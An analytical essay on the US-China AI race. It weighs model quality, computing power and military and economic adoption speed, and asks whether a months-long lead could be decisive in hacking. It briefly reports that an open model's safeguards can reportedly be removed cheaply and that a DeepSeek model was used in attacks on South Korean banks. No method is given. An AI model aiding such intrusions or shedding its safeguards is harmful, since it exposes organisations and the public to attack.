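How much military or economic power a country gets from AI depends on the quality of its models, how many copies it has the chips to run, and how quickly its companies and armed forces start using them. The United States leads in model quality and, by a wider margin, in the number of copies it can run. Nobody has a good measure of which country is ahead in using AI, but China probably leads in some industries.

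### How slow adoption uses up a lead

Suppose an American laboratory releases a model that can plan an army's supply deliveries, and a Chinese laboratory matches it six months later. If Chinese forces take one year to approve, buy and learn to use such a model, and American forces take two, Chinese forces will be using one six months before American forces are.

| Months after the American release | Event |
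|---|---|
| 0 | The American laboratory releases its model |
| 6 | A Chinese laboratory matches it |
| 18 | Chinese forces start using the Chinese model |
| 24 | American forces start using the American model |

A country's lead in using AI equals its lead in models plus its rival's adoption time minus its own. If the United States leads by 6 months in models but takes 24 months to adopt them, while China takes 12, the American lead in use is 6 + 12 − 24 = −6 months, so Chinese forces have the capability first. The lead in models would be cancelled even if American adoption took only six months longer than China's.

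The first adoption is usually the slowest, though. Once an army has approved the software and trained its staff, it may be able to swap in a newer model within weeks. If both armies can do that, the Chinese advantage lasts only from month 18 to month 24, after which American forces have the better model again.

### The number of copies

If the United States has seven times as much computing power as China, it can run about seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model. With computing power growing 3.3-fold a year in both countries, China would need about 20 months to be able to run as many copies as the United States can today. Estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from about three to ten times, which gives a lag of 11 to 23 months. Even 11 months is well above the four to six months by which Kimi K3 trailed in July.

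China's chip shortage probably matters more to its economy than to its armed forces. Giving hundreds of millions of workers an AI assistant takes a vast number of chips, but a team of military hackers might need only a few thousand, which Beijing could reserve for them. Even so, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that the Chinese military is trying to get round export controls because Chinese processors still lag behind American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

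### What official assessments say about Chinese military AI

The main American assessments of Chinese military AI give no lag in months. In its threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and says it is driving adoption at scale, at home and abroad. The section on AI gives one date, 2030, by which China aims to replace the United States as the world leader. The agencies do not estimate whether China will meet that target.

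The Department of War's latest annual report on the Chinese military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), mostly describes 2024. It found that Chinese language models had come closer to American ones that year. But it described the AI features that Chinese arms makers advertised as either "aspirational" or modest. Their unmanned systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, steer by remote control or give other extensive instructions.

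The People's Liberation Army (PLA) was also still working out how to fight with AI. The Pentagon says the PLA expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but that is a goal for the whole force, and a Chinese laboratory could match the best American model without bringing the PLA much closer to meeting it.

A third kind of evidence comes from what the PLA tries to buy. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to detect ships and submarines, and one was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many gave the supplier only three to six months to deliver, which is about as long as the American lead in models.

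These requests show what the PLA wants, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects worked or entered service. Most of the budgets were small, and the researchers found no major weapons among the requests. Some of the speed may therefore reflect cheap experiments, many of which the PLA probably expects to fail. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which would exclude some of the newest AI companies.

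More recent records show the PLA asking for Chinese models by name. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes notices that two House of Representatives committees collected. In October 2024 the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. It later requested DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise attacks on computer systems. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

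Chinese military developers can also use American models directly. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers used OpenAI and Anthropic models for this purpose. Where they can use American models, the American lead in models gives American forces less of an advantage.

### How quickly American forces adopt AI

The Pentagon gave most of its staff access to a leading commercial model only in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out. Its new platform, GenAI.mil, was meant to reach millions of people. It started with Google's Gemini, and officials planned to add xAI's Grok in early 2026. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) reported mixed reviews and many questions from users. Access to a chatbot also falls far short of using AI to plan operations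 or choose targets. Still, a shared platform should help the Pentagon adopt the next model faster.

In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that major American weapons programmes expected to take almost twelve years on average to deliver a first version. That figure can't be fairly compared with the PLA's three to six months, because the Chinese requests were for much smaller projects. But an American AI system that depends on a new aircraft or ship will arrive long after any six-month lead in models has ended.

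Disputes with developers can also delay the military's use of AI. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was to phase the models out over six months, and Anthropic challenged the government in court. Six months is about as long as the American lead, so a military that has to rebuild its tools around another company's model could lose much of the benefit of having American suppliers.

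### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that being first with a technology matters less to a country's power than spreading it through the economy. He thinks the most important technologies are useful in almost every industry, as electricity was. These raise productivity slowly, because companies have to reorganise their work and train people before they gain much. Ding thinks the usual account, in which a country becomes powerful by dominating a new industry and earning large profits while it is ahead, overlooks these technologies.

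Ding's main historical example is the competition between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany was ahead in much of science and dominated the new chemical industry. The United States was better at spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries, partly because it trained more ordinary mechanical engineers, and it became the leading economy. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s while American companies made wider use of computers.

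If AI spreads like electricity, a six-month lead in models will hardly matter to the economy. By 1920, almost four decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories. Wider adoption can outweigh a better model. Suppose American companies use a model that raises output by 20% on a tenth of their work, for a total gain of 2%. If Chinese companies use an older model that raises output by only 15%, but use it on a fifth of their work, their total gain is 3%.

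Chinese policy sounds much like Ding's advice. Chan told Congress that China's policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, not to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). Ding has been sceptical that China can carry this out. In a 2023 article he argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so his theory does not necessarily favour China.

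### Robots, factories and cheap models

The case for China is strongest in manufacturing. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, up from 51.1% in 2023, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. The same newsletter reports that China and Europe had the largest increases in companies' use of generative AI in 2025.

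The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) nevertheless calls China a secondary player, behind Japanese and European firms. The two claims are compatible, because one is about the robots a country installs and the other is about the companies that make them. Installing robots matters more to Ding's argument than making them. But most of these robots use little AI, so the 54% mainly shows that China has many factories where it could use better models later.

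Companies that develop AI show a similar pattern. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises and partly reprints a RAND study that compared 1,181 AI developers in the two countries. Chinese developers were more involved in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy, while American ones were more concentrated in software, healthcare, science and cybersecurity. RAND counted the companies that make AI products but did not measure how many customers use the products or how much those customers gain.

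China also controls many of the parts that AI-equipped machines need. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China could hold back American plans by restricting the supply of magnets and batteries, which go into robots and autonomous vehicles. A lead in models would be little help to a robot maker that could not buy motors. Rhodium also notes that restrictions would hurt China's own companies, because China needs foreign customers.

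Low prices help Chinese models spread abroad. Chan estimates that they offer about 90% of the capability of American models at a fraction of the cost. Gul reported in November that within a year of launch, Xiaomi's models reached nearly a fifth of all use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. That share probably overstates their popularity, because large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

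Price seems to matter less to ordinary users. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) point out in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* that most people use free versions and never see the difference in price. Their data end in May 2025, before most of the recent rise in Chinese open models.

Chinese open models are also in wide use across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees see this as a dangerous dependence, and they note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. On Ding's view, the United States also benefits if a cheap Chinese model makes an American company more productive, because the American economy gains whichever country built the model.

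The American advantage in chips may become more important as companies hand over longer tasks to AI. A factory that keeps hundreds of AI agents working around the clock needs far more computing power than one that asks a model a few questions a day, and Chinese companies could run short first. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions within two days of Kimi K3's launch, an early sign of such a shortage.

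### Could a few months be decisive?

The opposing view is that some capabilities could give a country a decisive advantage before its rival catches up. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough once AI does AI research itself. Hacking is the more immediate example, because a military hacking unit could start using a better model within days, without buying new weapons or retraining an army. In the formula above, both adoption times would be close to zero, so a six-month lead in models would remain a six-month lead in use.

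American and Chinese officials have both warned about the damage AI could do, but their warnings don't show that a lead of a few months would be enough to win a conflict. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to Axios. China's state security minister named the American models Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could turn software flaws into weapons, ABC News reports.

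To turn a lead in models into a military lead through hacking, an attacker would have to break into important systems, do it faster than defenders could repair them, and use the disruption to gain something lasting, such as a successful invasion. States can already break into such systems without today's AI. The Pentagon reports that a Chinese campaign called Volt Typhoon had gained access to American infrastructure by 2024. A better model might let hackers attack many more targets at once, which could matter a great deal at the start of a war.

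Defenders can also use a lead to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for this purpose from April 2026. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable at building attacks, so the partners had a head start of about four months. Because GLM-5.3 is an open model, its release ended their head start over criminals and other governments as well as over China. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, and concludes that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

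Many organisations have such poor security that models well behind the best can already break in, so the American lead offers them little protection. The same report describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's V4 was months behind the American frontier when it came out.

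British and American testers tried Kimi K3 on a network with no active defenders. Tests against skilled defenders could better show how much a few months matter. If the newest model regularly beat them and a model six months older regularly failed, the case that the lead is decisive would be much stronger, especially if the victims needed more than six months to fix the security flaws. The lead would matter less if defenders could keep out both models, or neither.

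Testing Ding's argument requires evidence over a longer period. The argument would be stronger if companies that reorganised their work around older models became more productive than companies that bought the newest ones and changed little. It would be weaker if the companies with the newest models kept pulling ahead, or if AI did so much of the work of adoption that new models spread in months. AI already has more than a billion users, so it may well spread faster than electricity did.
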